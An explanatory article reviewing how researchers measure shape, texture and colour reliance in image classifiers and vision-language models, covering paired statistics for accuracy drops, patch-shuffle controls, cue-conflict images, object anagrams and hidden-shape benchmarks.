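A model may recognise a cat in one 4×4 shuffle and miss it in another, depending on which pieces end up side by side. Suppose a model is always right on 40% of 800 pictures, always wrong on 20%, and right on each of the remaining 40% in half of all possible shuffles. With one random shuffle per picture, its measured accuracy varies around the true 60% with a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. With ten shuffles per picture, this falls to about 0.35 points. If every picture is shuffled in the same order, the chance effects of that order may not average out across pictures.

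Saxena and colleagues fixed one random draw per picture and severity, which makes their results repeatable. They argue that irregularities in the results therefore reflect the models rather than sampling, but a different draw might have given different results.

Repeating the shuffle also doesn't help with the uncertainty over which pictures are in the test. The way to limit that is to compare results picture by picture. Let $b$ be the share of pictures that a model got right before the transformation and wrong after it, and $g$ the share that went from wrong to right. The drop is $b - g$, and for $N$ pictures its standard error is

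$$\sqrt{\frac{b + g - (b-g)^2}{N}}$$

Averaged over all models and corruptions in Bench-C, $b$ was 12.0% and $g$ was 4.8%, so accuracy dropped by 7.2 points. If one model had these figures on the 849 questions under one corruption, the 95% confidence interval would be 7.2 ± 2.7 points. Treating the clean and damaged results as independent samples would widen the interval to ± 4.7 points.

Paired counts also help interpret cases in which damage seems to improve a model. Sui and colleagues list 28 combinations of model and corruption in which the mildest damage raised accuracy. Monkey-Chat, for example, gained 0.8 points under slight Gaussian blur, because 48 wrong answers became right and 41 right ones became wrong. If the blur had no overall effect and each of those 89 changes was equally likely to go either way, the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of about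 9, so a difference of 7 is unremarkable. None of the 28 gains is large enough to rule out chance by this test. Sui and colleagues show that the average RAS was negative in all 28 cases, but the gains in accuracy may need no explanation beyond chance.

A researcher can compare a shuffle with an edge map without using the results on the original pictures. Both drops start from the same accuracy on those pictures, $a_0$, so the difference between the drops equals the difference between the accuracies on shuffled pictures and on edge maps. The relevant counts are the number of pictures that the model recognised when shuffled but not as edge maps, and the number for which the reverse is true.

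These formulas are valid only if the test items are independent. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), a picture can come with up to four questions, and a poor edge map may lead to wrong answers on all of them. In such cases, a bootstrap should resample whole pictures. Each round draws a new set of pictures at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculates the drop. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval.

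### No common unit of strength

Even a precise comparison of drops doesn't establish which cue matters more, because a 4×4 shuffle and an edge map have no common unit of strength. If a VLM loses 20 points on the shuffle and 40 on the edge map, it may depend more on texture than on shape, but the edge map may also have removed more of what makes a picture recognisable.

Whether shape or texture appears to matter more can depend on the strength of the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues trained an older ResNet-50 with a basic recipe. It retained 92% of its accuracy under a 2×2 shuffle, 83% at 3×3, 55% at 4×4, 28% at 6×6 and 7% at 8×8. Under a filter that smooths away texture, it retained 80%. Comparing this with the 3×3 shuffle suggests that texture matters slightly more than shape, but comparing it with the 4×4 shuffle suggests that shape matters much more. The order also reverses between 3×3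 and 4×4 for both newer networks on which Burgert and colleagues report a 4×4 shuffle.

Testing several strengths at least reveals such reversals. *The Illusion of Grounding* sets out this kind of design, with Gaussian blur of width 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 pixels and crops that leave 50, 25, 10 or 5% of the object visible. Plotting accuracy against strength shows whether a model's accuracy falls steadily or suddenly. But the blur and crop curves have different horizontal axes, so the settings alone don't show whether a 4-pixel blur is as severe as a crop that leaves 10% of the object visible.

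Edge maps pose an extra difficulty because they have no mild version. Lowering the threshold adds lines, but even the densest map lacks colour and shading. A researcher could fade the photograph into its edge map, but every cue would remain faintly visible until the last step.

Researchers can bring different transformations closer to a common scale in three ways. They can use image metrics to estimate how much of each cue remains in the altered picture. They can run controls that reproduce a side effect, such as seams, without removing the cue. They can also test how well people recognise the altered pictures, then choose settings that people find equally hard.

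### Twelve networks and twenty people

Burgert and colleagues used all three, with two transformations for each cue. Patch shuffling and patch rotation reduce shape information. Bilateral filtering and Gaussian blur reduce texture. Greyscale conversion and channel shuffling, which swaps the red, green and blue values, reduce colour.

They checked the shape and texture transformations on 800 ImageNet photographs with four metrics:

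- **Local variance** is the average variance in brightness within windows 11 pixels wide, relative to the original.
- **High-frequency energy** is the share of the picture's variation that lies in fine detail, again relative to the original.
- **Edge-SSIM** applies a standard measure of structural similarity to the Sobel edge strengths of the two pictures.
- **Gradient correlation** is the correlation between changes in brightness at the same positions in the two pictures, averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions.

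Local variance and high-frequency energy are meant to track texture, while edge-SSIM and gradient correlation are meant to track shape. Burgert and colleagues cap both texture metrics at 1.

| Transformation | Local variance | High-frequency energy | Edge-SSIM | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 patch shuffle | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.205 | 0.147 |
| 6×6 patch rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.247 |
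| Bilateral filter | 0.548 | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.855 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.392 | 0.306 | 0.744 | 0.579 |

Of the five smoothing methods compared, bilateral filtering offered the best compromise between removing texture and preserving edges. Median filtering and box blur removed more texture but damaged edges more. A denoising method preserved edges well but left about 70% of the texture score.

For the main experiment, Burgert and colleagues selected 50 ImageNet photographs for each of 16 everyday categories, such as dog, knife and airplane. Twenty people viewed the pictures in one of five versions: original, 3×3 shuffle, 6×6 shuffle, bilateral filter or greyscale. No one saw the same photograph twice. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of noise to interrupt visual processing. The participant then clicked one of the 16 category names or a button marked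 "not clear". Twelve networks classified the same pictures. The table gives the accuracy of people and some of the networks on the originals, and the share of that accuracy they retained on altered versions.

| | Original accuracy (%) | 3×3 shuffle (% retained) | 6×6 shuffle (% retained) | Bilateral filter (% retained) | Greyscale (% retained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
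| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 95.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 93.1 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6 | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 92.9 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (ViT encoder) | 93.6 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues interpret the 3×3 shuffle as removing global shape and the 6×6 shuffle as removing local shape. They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the improvement from 28% to 62% under the 6×6 shuffle must come from training.

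CLIP was closest to people under both shuffles and the bilateral filter, and under the 6×6 shuffle it retained almost exactly as much accuracy as they did. On greyscale pictures, EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions encourages more human-like features. That is plausible, but CLIP also learned from 400 million pictures, and the study didn't test a network trained on the same pictures without captions.

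The human results provide a rough common scale for comparing the shuffle with the filter. People found the 3×3 shuffle and the bilateral filter about equally easy. The older ResNet-50 retained 83% of its accuracy under that shuffle and 80% under the filter, and CLIP retained 96% and 95%, so neither model depended clearly more on one cue than the other. The evidence for local shape comes from the 6×6 shuffle, where people also lost nearly a quarter of their accuracy, though the older ResNet-50 still did far worse. No filter strength in the human experiment was as hard as that shuffle. A fairer comparison would have used a stronger filter, one that also made people lose 24% of their accuracy.

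The metrics also show that the manipulations differed in strength. The 6×6 shuffle removed 82% of the average shape score, while the bilateral filter removed only 48% of the average texture score, so the networks still had some texture to use.

A second experiment partly answers this objection. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five sets of aerial and satellite pictures and applied the same kinds of transformation at increasing strengths. Bilateral filtering substantially reduced accuracy on every set, so it can detect a network's dependence on texture. Networks trained on medical pictures depended more on colour, though results varied widely between datasets. Patch shuffling was again the most harmful transformation on everyday photographs. When Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once from these photographs, networks did best with only shape left, worse with only texture,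 and failed almost completely with only colour.

Most individual classes followed the same pattern, with 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes losing more accuracy under a 6×6 shuffle than under bilateral filtering. The exceptions that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, stone walls and zebras.

### The control for seams

To test whether the seams alone caused the losses, Burgert and colleagues shuffled a picture, cut out a strip two pixels wide along each seam, and laid the resulting grid over the original. This added the seams but left the picture's parts in place. The last column below gives the loss from the grid as a share of the loss from the full shuffle.

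| Network | Grid | Overlay (% retained) | Shuffle (% retained) | Share of the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 4×4 | 80.9 | 54.8 | 42 |
| ResNet-50, basic recipe | 8×8 | 54.0 | 6.9 | 49 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 4×4 | 87.0 | 83.7 | 80 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 8×8 | 55.4 | 34.4 | 68 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 4×4 | 95.7 | 85.9 | 30 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 8×8 | 91.1 | 34.7 | 14 |

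Shuffling always lowered accuracy more than the grid did, which supports Burgert and colleagues' conclusion that seams can't explain the whole effect. But seams could explain a large part of it. For the ResNet-50 trained with the modern recipe, the 4×4 grid alone caused four fifths of the drop in accuracy.

That share may be too high because a strip laid over an intact picture can create three borders, one down its middle and one on each side, while a real seam is a single border between two pieces. The grid also covers a little of the object. Even so, the networks differ enough that this control is needed for each model tested on shuffled pictures. Burgert and colleagues don't report it for CLIP.

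The modern recipe for ResNet-50 included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such training may make shuffled pictures less unusual for a network. If CutMix helped mainly by exposing the network to seams, the modern network should have kept much more of its accuracy than the older one on the 8×8 grid control. It retained 55.4%, compared with 54.0% for the older network. Under the 8×8 shuffle, the modern network retained 34.4% and the older one 6.9%.

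### Weak points of the study

Burgert and colleagues chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence. These pictures are probably easy, with a large object in a typical pose. They also suit the features that a ResNet-50 uses, which complicates comparisons with other networks and with people. Texture may matter more in less typical pictures. On the full ImageNet classes, the average class retained 62% of its accuracy under bilateral filtering and 24% under the 6×6 shuffle, compared with 80% and 28% for the older ResNet-50 on the selected pictures. But choosing among 1,000 classes is harder than choosing among 16, so the selection may explain only part of this difference.

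The scoring rule was also strict. A network's answer counted as correct only if the probabilities for all the ImageNet classes within the right category added up to more than 0.5. A network that gave "dog" 0.45 and every other category less was marked wrong, while people got credit for choosing "dog" even when unsure. When Burgert and colleagues took the most probable class instead, the older ResNet-50 retained 36% rather than 28% under the 6×6 shuffle, and 84% rather than 80% under the filter. The order of the transformations stayed the same. ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75% under the 6×6 shuffle, which nearly closes its gap with people. The threshold also complicates chance correction, because a network that spreads its probability evenly over the categories scores 0 rather than 1 in 16.

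The texture metrics can't show whether shuffling preserves texture. Shuffling leaves the variance inside each square unchanged, and the seams between squares add contrast and fine detail, which can only raise the scores. Both scores are capped at 1, which hides the effect of the added edges. A 28×28 shuffle, which destroys a zebra's stripes, would still score close to 1.

The shape metrics compare the two pictures position by position, so moving an intact cat 40 pixels to the right would sharply lower both scores without changing its shape. A low score after a shuffle therefore confirms that parts of the picture have moved, but it doesn't show whether the cat has lost its outline or only an ear.

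Edge maps would produce even stranger results. One white line through an 11-pixel window of black gives a variance of about 5,400, while fur whose brightness has a standard deviation of 20 levels gives 400. Even if only one window in five contained such a line, the average would be above 1,000. Measured by local variance, the edge map would appear to keep all of the cat's texture. These metrics can't put an edge map and a shuffle on a common scale.

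The confidence intervals are narrow for a study of this size. People's retained accuracy under the 6×6 shuffle has an interval of ± 0.9 points, and the significance tests use four values per group. The interval probably describes how closely groups of participants agree. Choosing a different 800 photographs could by itself change an accuracy of 74% by about 3 points either way. The 49-point gap between people and the older ResNet-50 is too large to come from the choice of photographs, but the half-point gap between people and CLIP is not meaningful.

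CLIP is the only VLM that Burgert and colleagues tested. Its listed size equals that of the plain ViT, so that figure covers only the image encoder. They did not test generative VLMs or edge maps. Their results suggest that the image encoder in a model such as LLaVA may tolerate both shuffling and smoothing well, but they don't show how much accuracy the model's written answers would lose.

### Specification of a sound test

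A test that compares patch shuffling with edge maps in VLMs should meet these requirements.

1. **Pictures.** Use at least 800 photographs, spread evenly over the classes, and choose them without consulting any model in the test. Record the size and position of each object.
2. **Answers.** Take the wrong options from the same broad category as the right one. Keep the wording and the options fixed, and run every model once without pictures.
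3. **Shuffles.** Use grids from 2×2 to 8×8, with ten random orders for each picture at each size.
4. **Edge maps.** Use Canny's method at several thresholds and one learned detector, and resize the photographs before extracting the edges.
5. **Controls.** Include a grid overlay at each grid size, greyscale pictures, and a smoothing filter that reduces texture while keeping colour.
6. **People.** Have people classify all the versions, and compare models at settings where people retain the same share of their accuracy, such as 90% and 75%.
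7. **Stages.** Train a linear probe on the encoder's features for each version, to separate a loss in the encoder from a failure to write the right word.
8. **Reporting.** Give $a_0$, $a$, $c$ and the image-free accuracy for every condition, with paired intervals from resampling whole pictures. Rank two transformations only if the order holds at every setting matched on people.

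## Relying on a cue, preferring it and being able to use it

A test built to that specification would measure how much accuracy a VLM loses without a cue. It wouldn't show which cue the model follows when two conflict, or how well the model could do with one cue alone. Researchers have used the word "bias" for all three, so some of their results look contradictory when they are about different things.

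### Three quantities and their tests

Cue reliance is how much a model's accuracy on normal pictures depends on a cue. To measure it, a researcher removes the cue, keeps the others and records the drop in accuracy. The drop equals the reliance only if the transformation removes that cue and changes nothing else.

Cue preference is which cue a model follows when two cues point to different answers. Measuring it takes pictures that set the cues in conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. If $n_c$ answers follow cue $c$ and $n_d$ follow cue $d$, then

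$$\text{preference for } c \text{ over } d = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_d}$$

Cue capability is a model's ability to identify an object from one cue alone. Researchers measure it by presenting only that cue and comparing the model's accuracy with guessing.

What a transformation measures depends on what it leaves in the picture. The drop in accuracy under a 4×4 shuffle mostly measures reliance on global shape. An edge map keeps little except contours, so accuracy on edge maps is closer to a measure of how well a model can use contours than of how much it relies on texture. A filter that smooths the cat's fur but keeps its colours is a better test of reliance on texture.

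Kihara and colleagues tested the same networks in all three ways, using conflict pictures, pictures with colour and texture removed, and shuffled patches.

### A model with two routes to every answer

Suppose a model could name every object from either its shape alone or its texture alone. It would still recognize a cat in a photograph if a researcher removed just one of these cues. Its accuracy would not drop in either case, so by this test the model would rely on neither cue. Yet it would fail completely if the researcher removed both and nothing else identified the animal.

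If the model is shown a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, the shape route leads to "cat" and the texture route to "elephant", but the model can give only one answer. It might always follow the shape, always follow the texture, or follow each half the time. Its preference for shape could therefore be anything from 0 to 100% without any change in its reliance on either cue or its ability to use either. Ordinary training photographs do little to determine this preference, because in them both routes lead to the same answer.

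A small drop therefore shows that a cue is replaceable, not that it is unused. The same reasoning applies to less perfect models. Suppose texture alone is enough for a share $p_T$ of photographs and shape alone for a share $p_S$, and the model is right whenever at least one route works. Removing texture costs it only the photographs where texture works and shape doesn't. If the two routes succeed independently,

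$$\text{drop without texture} = p_T(1 - p_S)$$

Two models might each identify 80% of objects from texture alone, while one identifies 95% from shape alone and the other 30%. If either cue is enough for a correct answer and the two fail independently, removing texture lowers the first model's accuracy by 4 points and the second's by 56. Teaching a model to use shape better will therefore shrink its measured reliance on texture, even if its use of texture doesn't change. In practice, the two cues probably tend to fail on the same photographs, such as those of small or badly lit animals, which makes the drops smaller.

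Cues can also be useful only together. A model might answer "leopard" only when it detects both spots and a cat's outline. Removing either cue would make the model miss every leopard, and neither cue alone would be enough for it to identify one.

Preference is also a poor guide to reliance. Burgert and colleagues point out that when two cues conflict, a model may follow one because it is more salient, even if the model depends more on the other in normal pictures.

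### Cue-conflict images

The usual pictures for measuring preference come from the 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another. A program adjusts the pixels until a classifier's features match those of a content picture, say a cat, while certain statistics of the features match those of a style picture, say elephant skin. The statistics form a Gram matrix:

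$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p) \, F_j(p)$$

Here $F_i(p)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at position $p$. Summing over all positions discards where each feature occurred, so shuffling patches of the elephant skin would change the matrix only through the seams between patches.

According to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Geirhos and colleagues first considered building the set from purer pictures, such as sketches, but these were too unfamiliar for the networks of the time. They then combined 160 shape sources with 48 texture sources from sixteen categories and kept 1,280 of the 7,680 possible pairs. In 80 of those, both sources belong to the same category, which leaves 1,200 real conflicts.

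The score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

The shape-bias score excludes answers that match neither shape nor texture. People scored 96% and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 22%, which led to the claim that such networks favour texture.

### Shape bias in VLMs

Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, gave the same pictures to VLMs. The models answered a multiple-choice question that listed all sixteen categories. In a separate test, they wrote a short description, and a program found the category closest to it. These are some of the scores for multiple choice, with other models and people for comparison:

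| | Shape bias (%) | Answers matching either cue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22.3 | 67.3 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | 20.8 | 71.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4V | 47.9 | 69.8 |
| Emu2-Chat | 52.9 | 75.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 59.2 | 82.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 61.4 | 80.8 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
| InstructBLIP (Vicuna 7B) | 73.8 | 72.3 |
| People | 96 | – |

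For LLaVA-1.5, the percentages correspond to 595 answers that followed shape, 374 that followed texture and 231 that matched neither.

Gavrikov and colleagues give the range for VLMs as 52.9–73.8%, excluding GPT-4V, which they treat as an outlier partly because it refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. With or without GPT-4V, VLMs fall between the ResNet-50 and people, and most follow shape more often than texture.

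It is less clear that the language model is responsible. Gavrikov and colleagues stress that most VLMs had a higher shape bias than CLIP ViT-L/14. But when they compared each of eleven VLMs with its own encoder, shape bias was higher in five VLMs and lower in six. The differences ranged from −9.5 to +7.4 points, and only four were statistically significant, two in each direction. Adding a language model changes which pictures a system gets right, but on this evidence it doesn't reliably increase shape bias.

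Training on captions alone doesn't explain the result either, since CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder scored no higher than the ordinary ResNet-50. The training goal can still matter a great deal within one architecture. The shape bias of a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder fell from 59.8% to 32.1% after further training on ImageNet's labels.

The wording of the question also changes the score. Gavrikov and colleagues asked models to identify "the primary shape" or "the primary texture", and then had a language model search for more effective wordings. Across the wordings they tried, InternVL-Chat 1.1 scored from about 49% to 72%, with similar accuracy. The search used the test pictures, so the wordings it found may not work as well on other pictures. People can also change which cue they follow, but only partly. In a 2019 study, participants who had to ignore shape still followed it about 70% of the time.

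LLaVA-NeXT 7B usually gave one option nearly all the probability, and the shape and texture categories were its two most likely options for only 17.7% of the pictures. Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder passes on both cues and the language model then effectively disregards one. The shifts caused by changing the prompt suggest a weaker conclusion, that the disregarded cue is still available and the model can use it when asked a different question.

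Altering the pictures had a much larger effect than rewording the question. Adding heavy random noise, which obscures fine surface detail, raised LLaVA-NeXT 7B's shape bias from 59.2% to 89.5%. Shuffling the pictures as 28×28 patches lowered it to 8.4%. For InternVL-Chat 1.1, the extremes were 91.7% and 6.1%. The models were unchanged, so shape bias depends on the pictures as well as the model. If the original conflict pictures show one cue more clearly than the other, that will also affect the score.

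### Objections to cue-conflict images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the 2019 pictures favour one cue and the experiment with people favours the other. They raise three objections, which later work lets us check at least in part.

The first is that the texture cue also carries colour and bits of contour. Kim and colleagues found signs of this when they compared many classifiers' accuracy on the two cues with their accuracy on silhouettes and edge maps, category by category. Accuracy on the texture cue correlated somewhat with accuracy on these shape-only pictures, as it would if the texture cue contained some shape. Accuracy on the shape cue tracked accuracy on edge maps but not on silhouettes, so a high shape bias may reflect sensitivity to local contours more than to global shape.

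The second objection is that style transfer covers the whole picture, so the elephant skin fills the background as well as the cat. If the cat takes up a third of the picture, the other two thirds contain only elephant texture. A network that adds up local evidence over all positions will then tend towards "elephant" even if it has no inherent preference for texture. Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested 86 networks on versions of these pictures with the background texture masked out. Accuracy-corrected shape bias rose consistently, by about as much as it does after training on repainted pictures. Masking also makes the outline easier to see, but either way the score changed without any change in the networks.

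The third objection is that people in the 2019 experiment answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories. Someone unsure whether to answer "cat" or "elephant" could match the outline to an icon. Results from the participants who kept following shape when told to ignore it partly address this objection, unless those participants answered with the same icons.

A later experiment suggests another reason for the high human score. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the shape or the texture in conflict pictures and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture. People are unlikely to choose a texture they can't identify, so part of the 96% is probably due to textures that were hard to recognize.

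Kim and colleagues also object to the shape bias score because a model that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same 80% as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When classifiers trained on ImageNet could choose among all its classes, the convolutional ones identified an average of 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. With a restricted list, they identified 20% and 30%. Applying the formula to these averages gives a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted list.

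The older method has two points in its favor. First, Gavrikov and colleagues found that all nineteen VLMs missed both cues on only 6 of the 1,200 pictures, so at least one cue is nearly always legible to some model. Second, the alternative of removing cues also has weaknesses. Kim and colleagues complain that Burgert's method doesn't fully account for low-level texture and still depends on ratios. The texture complaint has some force, since the bilateral filter left about half of the texture score in place. The complaint about ratios is weaker, because retained accuracy compares a model with itself and Burgert and colleagues also report the original accuracy, so readers won't mistake a weak model for a strong one.

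### Presenting one cue at a time

Kim and colleagues propose to replace the conflict with separate tests of each cue. Their set, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 pictures in twenty categories. Ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, are easiest to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, by texture. A model ranks all the labels it knows, and its score for a cue is the mean reciprocal rank,

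$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$. A correct first choice counts 1, a correct second choice 0.5 and a correct tenth choice 0.1. Agreement among people was much better than on the conflict pictures, at 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet ranked the right label first for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. Both figures measure how well the networks can use a cue. Comparing them is of limited use because the two sets of pictures show different categories, and hourglasses may be harder to recognize than strawberries.

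### Object anagrams

Doshi and colleagues used object anagrams to change the object while keeping the local texture the same. An object anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same sixteen square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

To make a pair, they used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. At every step, the model estimates the noise in the picture as it stands, using a prompt for a wolf, and in the rearranged picture, using a prompt for an elephant. The program puts the second estimate back into the first arrangement, combines it with the first estimate and uses the result to remove some of the noise. The picture gradually becomes a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Both prompts ask for a painting in plain black paint on a grey background,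 so that neither animal can be identified from surface detail.

An anagram avoids the seams and broken contours of ordinary patch shuffling, because both arrangements are coherent pictures.

A model gets credit only if it identifies both members of a pair. For $N$ pairs, the Configural Shape Score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{both pictures in pair } i \text{ correct}\big]$$

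A model that responded only to the contents of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would score 0. Random guessing among the nine animal categories scores 1 in 81, or 1.2%. Suppressing texture alone doesn't raise this score, though it can raise shape bias.

| Model | Trained on | CSS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Pictures with text | 77.8 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures with text | 77.8 |
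| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Pictures without labels | 61.1 |
| ViT-B/16 with rotary position encoding | Labelled pictures | 51.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Labelled pictures | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Labelled pictures | 16.7 |
| BagNet-33 | Labelled pictures | 5.5 |

The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance. Rotary position encoding represents the squares' positions relative to each other instead of giving each a fixed position, and the same architecture scored more than twice as high with it. SigLIP and the ordinary ViT-B/16 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (75.0% and 76.4%), so a test on normal photographs would not have revealed the difference between them.

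A score of 77.8% on 72 pairs has a 95% interval of nearly ten points either way, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The overall ranking is more reliable, because the scores correlated at 0.99 with those on a second set of 1,440 pairs.

Some of the gap between SigLIP and the ViT may have other causes. Doshi and colleagues scored SigLIP by comparing pictures with category names, but used the ViT's ImageNet classifier. SigLIP was probably also trained on many more paintings. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can classify single anagram pictures, but the joint criterion magnifies any general difficulty with the style. A model that had an independent 50% chance of getting each picture right would score 25%, slightly more than the ViT did.

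They also considered whether a model could recognise the animals from the borders between pieces. BagNets, whose small windows can straddle those borders, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so very local border cues are not enough. They then restricted attention in DINOv2's middle layers to encoder squares at most two steps away, and performance fell sharply. Blocking the near squares instead did little harm. This shows that DINOv2 combines information from beyond the immediate neighbourhood, but not necessarily from across the whole animal, since a puzzle piece is at least four squares wide.

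The score also separates capability from preference. Training on repainted pictures, training against adversarial changes, and silencing all but the most active units each raised shape bias substantially but raised CSS little or not at all. Across all 86 networks, the two scores correlated at 0.64. CSS predicted robustness to noise better than shape bias did (0.81 against 0.62), as well as how far a network used the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32).

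The high scores of SigLIP and EVA-CLIP show that the kind of encoder VLMs use can capture the arrangement of parts. But none of the 86 networks writes answers, so the scores don't show how much this information affects a VLM's written answers.

### Matching shapes and textures

*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025) tests models that write answers. Each test picture has four panels, and the model must say which of panels B, C and D has the same shape, or the same texture, as panel A. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The model doesn't have to name the shape or texture, so it can't fail for lack of the right word.

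A program made the flat shapes by cutting out regions of photographs where one colour channel passed a random threshold. Most of the shapes don't look like any particular object. The table gives percentage accuracy on them, first in white on black and then with one random texture inside the shape and another behind it.

| | Plain | Plain, rotated | Textured | Textured, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
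| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 98 | 78 | 58 |
| Grok 2 Vision | 99 | 96 | 84 | 77 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 91 | 95 | 74 | 63 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 94 | 95 | 67 | 61 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The models were nearly perfect when given only an outline. Rotation alone made little difference, but when textures were present it lowered Gemini's score by 20 points. The models can clearly use shape to some extent, but they lose much of that ability when irrelevant texture is present. Part of the difficulty is finding the shape, because its border lies between two busy patterns instead of between black and white.

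Shapes of familiar objects, such as cars or cats, were easier than abstract ones. In the hardest condition, Gemini matched 77% of the familiar shapes and 58% of the abstract ones. Eppel and colleagues infer that the models work with descriptions close to language rather than with raw shape. As support, they had one model describe each panel in words and a second model choose from the descriptions alone, which raised Gemini's score in the hardest condition from 58% to 68%. The descriptions therefore contain enough information to account for the scores, but this doesn't prove that the models use verbal descriptions internally.

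The same study shows how much a capability score depends on the readout method. Comparing CLIP's vectors for the panels directly gave 40% accuracy on textured, rotated abstract shapes, barely above guessing. A small network that Eppel and colleagues trained to extract shape from the same vectors reached 80%. CLIP had encoded much of the shape, but other information dominated the direct comparison. Networks trained from scratch for the task were almost perfect, so the pictures contained the information needed to solve it.

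Texture was not consistently easier. On flat textures, with the shape and background changing, GPT-4o and o4-mini both scored 88% and people scored 98%. On materials in realistic 3D scenes, GPT-4o scored 91% and people 93%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 66%. These are among the newest models in the study, so the scores don't cover VLMs released since mid-2025.

### Shapes hidden in scenes

A harder test hides a shape in the layout of a whole scene. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IllusionBench, a set of about 32,500 pictures made with ControlNet, a program that makes an image generator follow a given outline. For example, the houses and trees of a medieval village might form a cat. The three parts of the set hide everyday objects, company logos and emoji-like icons in eleven kinds of scene.

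This design responds to another objection to cue-conflict images, that style transfer damages the shape and gives the whole picture a uniform texture. It also removes the forced choice by scoring separately whether a reply names the hidden shape and whether it names the scene, so a model can get both right.

Most models named between 10 and 30% of the hidden shapes, and nearly all did better on the scenes. GPT-4o named more shapes than any open model on all three parts. Human annotators answered correctly about 96% of the time, but they had seen instructions and worked examples, so Hemmat and colleagues warn against comparing their scores directly with the models' scores. Giving some models up to eight worked examples had mixed effects.

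Hemmat and colleagues tested each model only on shapes it had already recognised as plain black-and-white figures, so the failures don't come from the shapes being unrecognisable to the model. As with the textured blobs, a model that recognises a shape in isolation may fail to find it in a crowded picture.

They conclude that VLMs remain biased towards scene and texture, like earlier classifiers. The evidence supports "scene" better than "texture". A model that answers "village" may well have recognised dozens of small shapes, the houses, while missing the large one. It would then be weak at recognising global shape but still able to recognise local shape.

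A later test, *SemVink* (2025), first asks an open question about hidden content. If the model misses it, the test then asks whether the picture contains, say, a cat silhouette. A "yes" to this second question is weak evidence unless the model also says "no" when asked about shapes that aren't there. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) uses two more datasets of this kind, IllusoryVQA and HC-Bench. It also cites another benchmark called IllusionBench, from 2025, which covers visual illusions in general, so scores under that name may not be comparable.

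### Opposite results from one model

The table shows results for the same model side by side. The figures for removed cues come from Heinert and colleagues, who removed texture with diffusion and the arrangement of parts with Voronoi shuffling.

| Model | Test | Shape | Texture | The model looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Cues in conflict: share of answers following each | 60% | 40% | Shape-led |
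| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Cue removed: points lost without it | 3.6 | 13.1 | Texture-led |
| Llama 4 Scout | Cue to match in flat pictures: accuracy | 63% | 75% | Texture-led |
| Llama 4 Scout | Cue to match in 3D scenes: accuracy | 79% | 71% | Shape-led |

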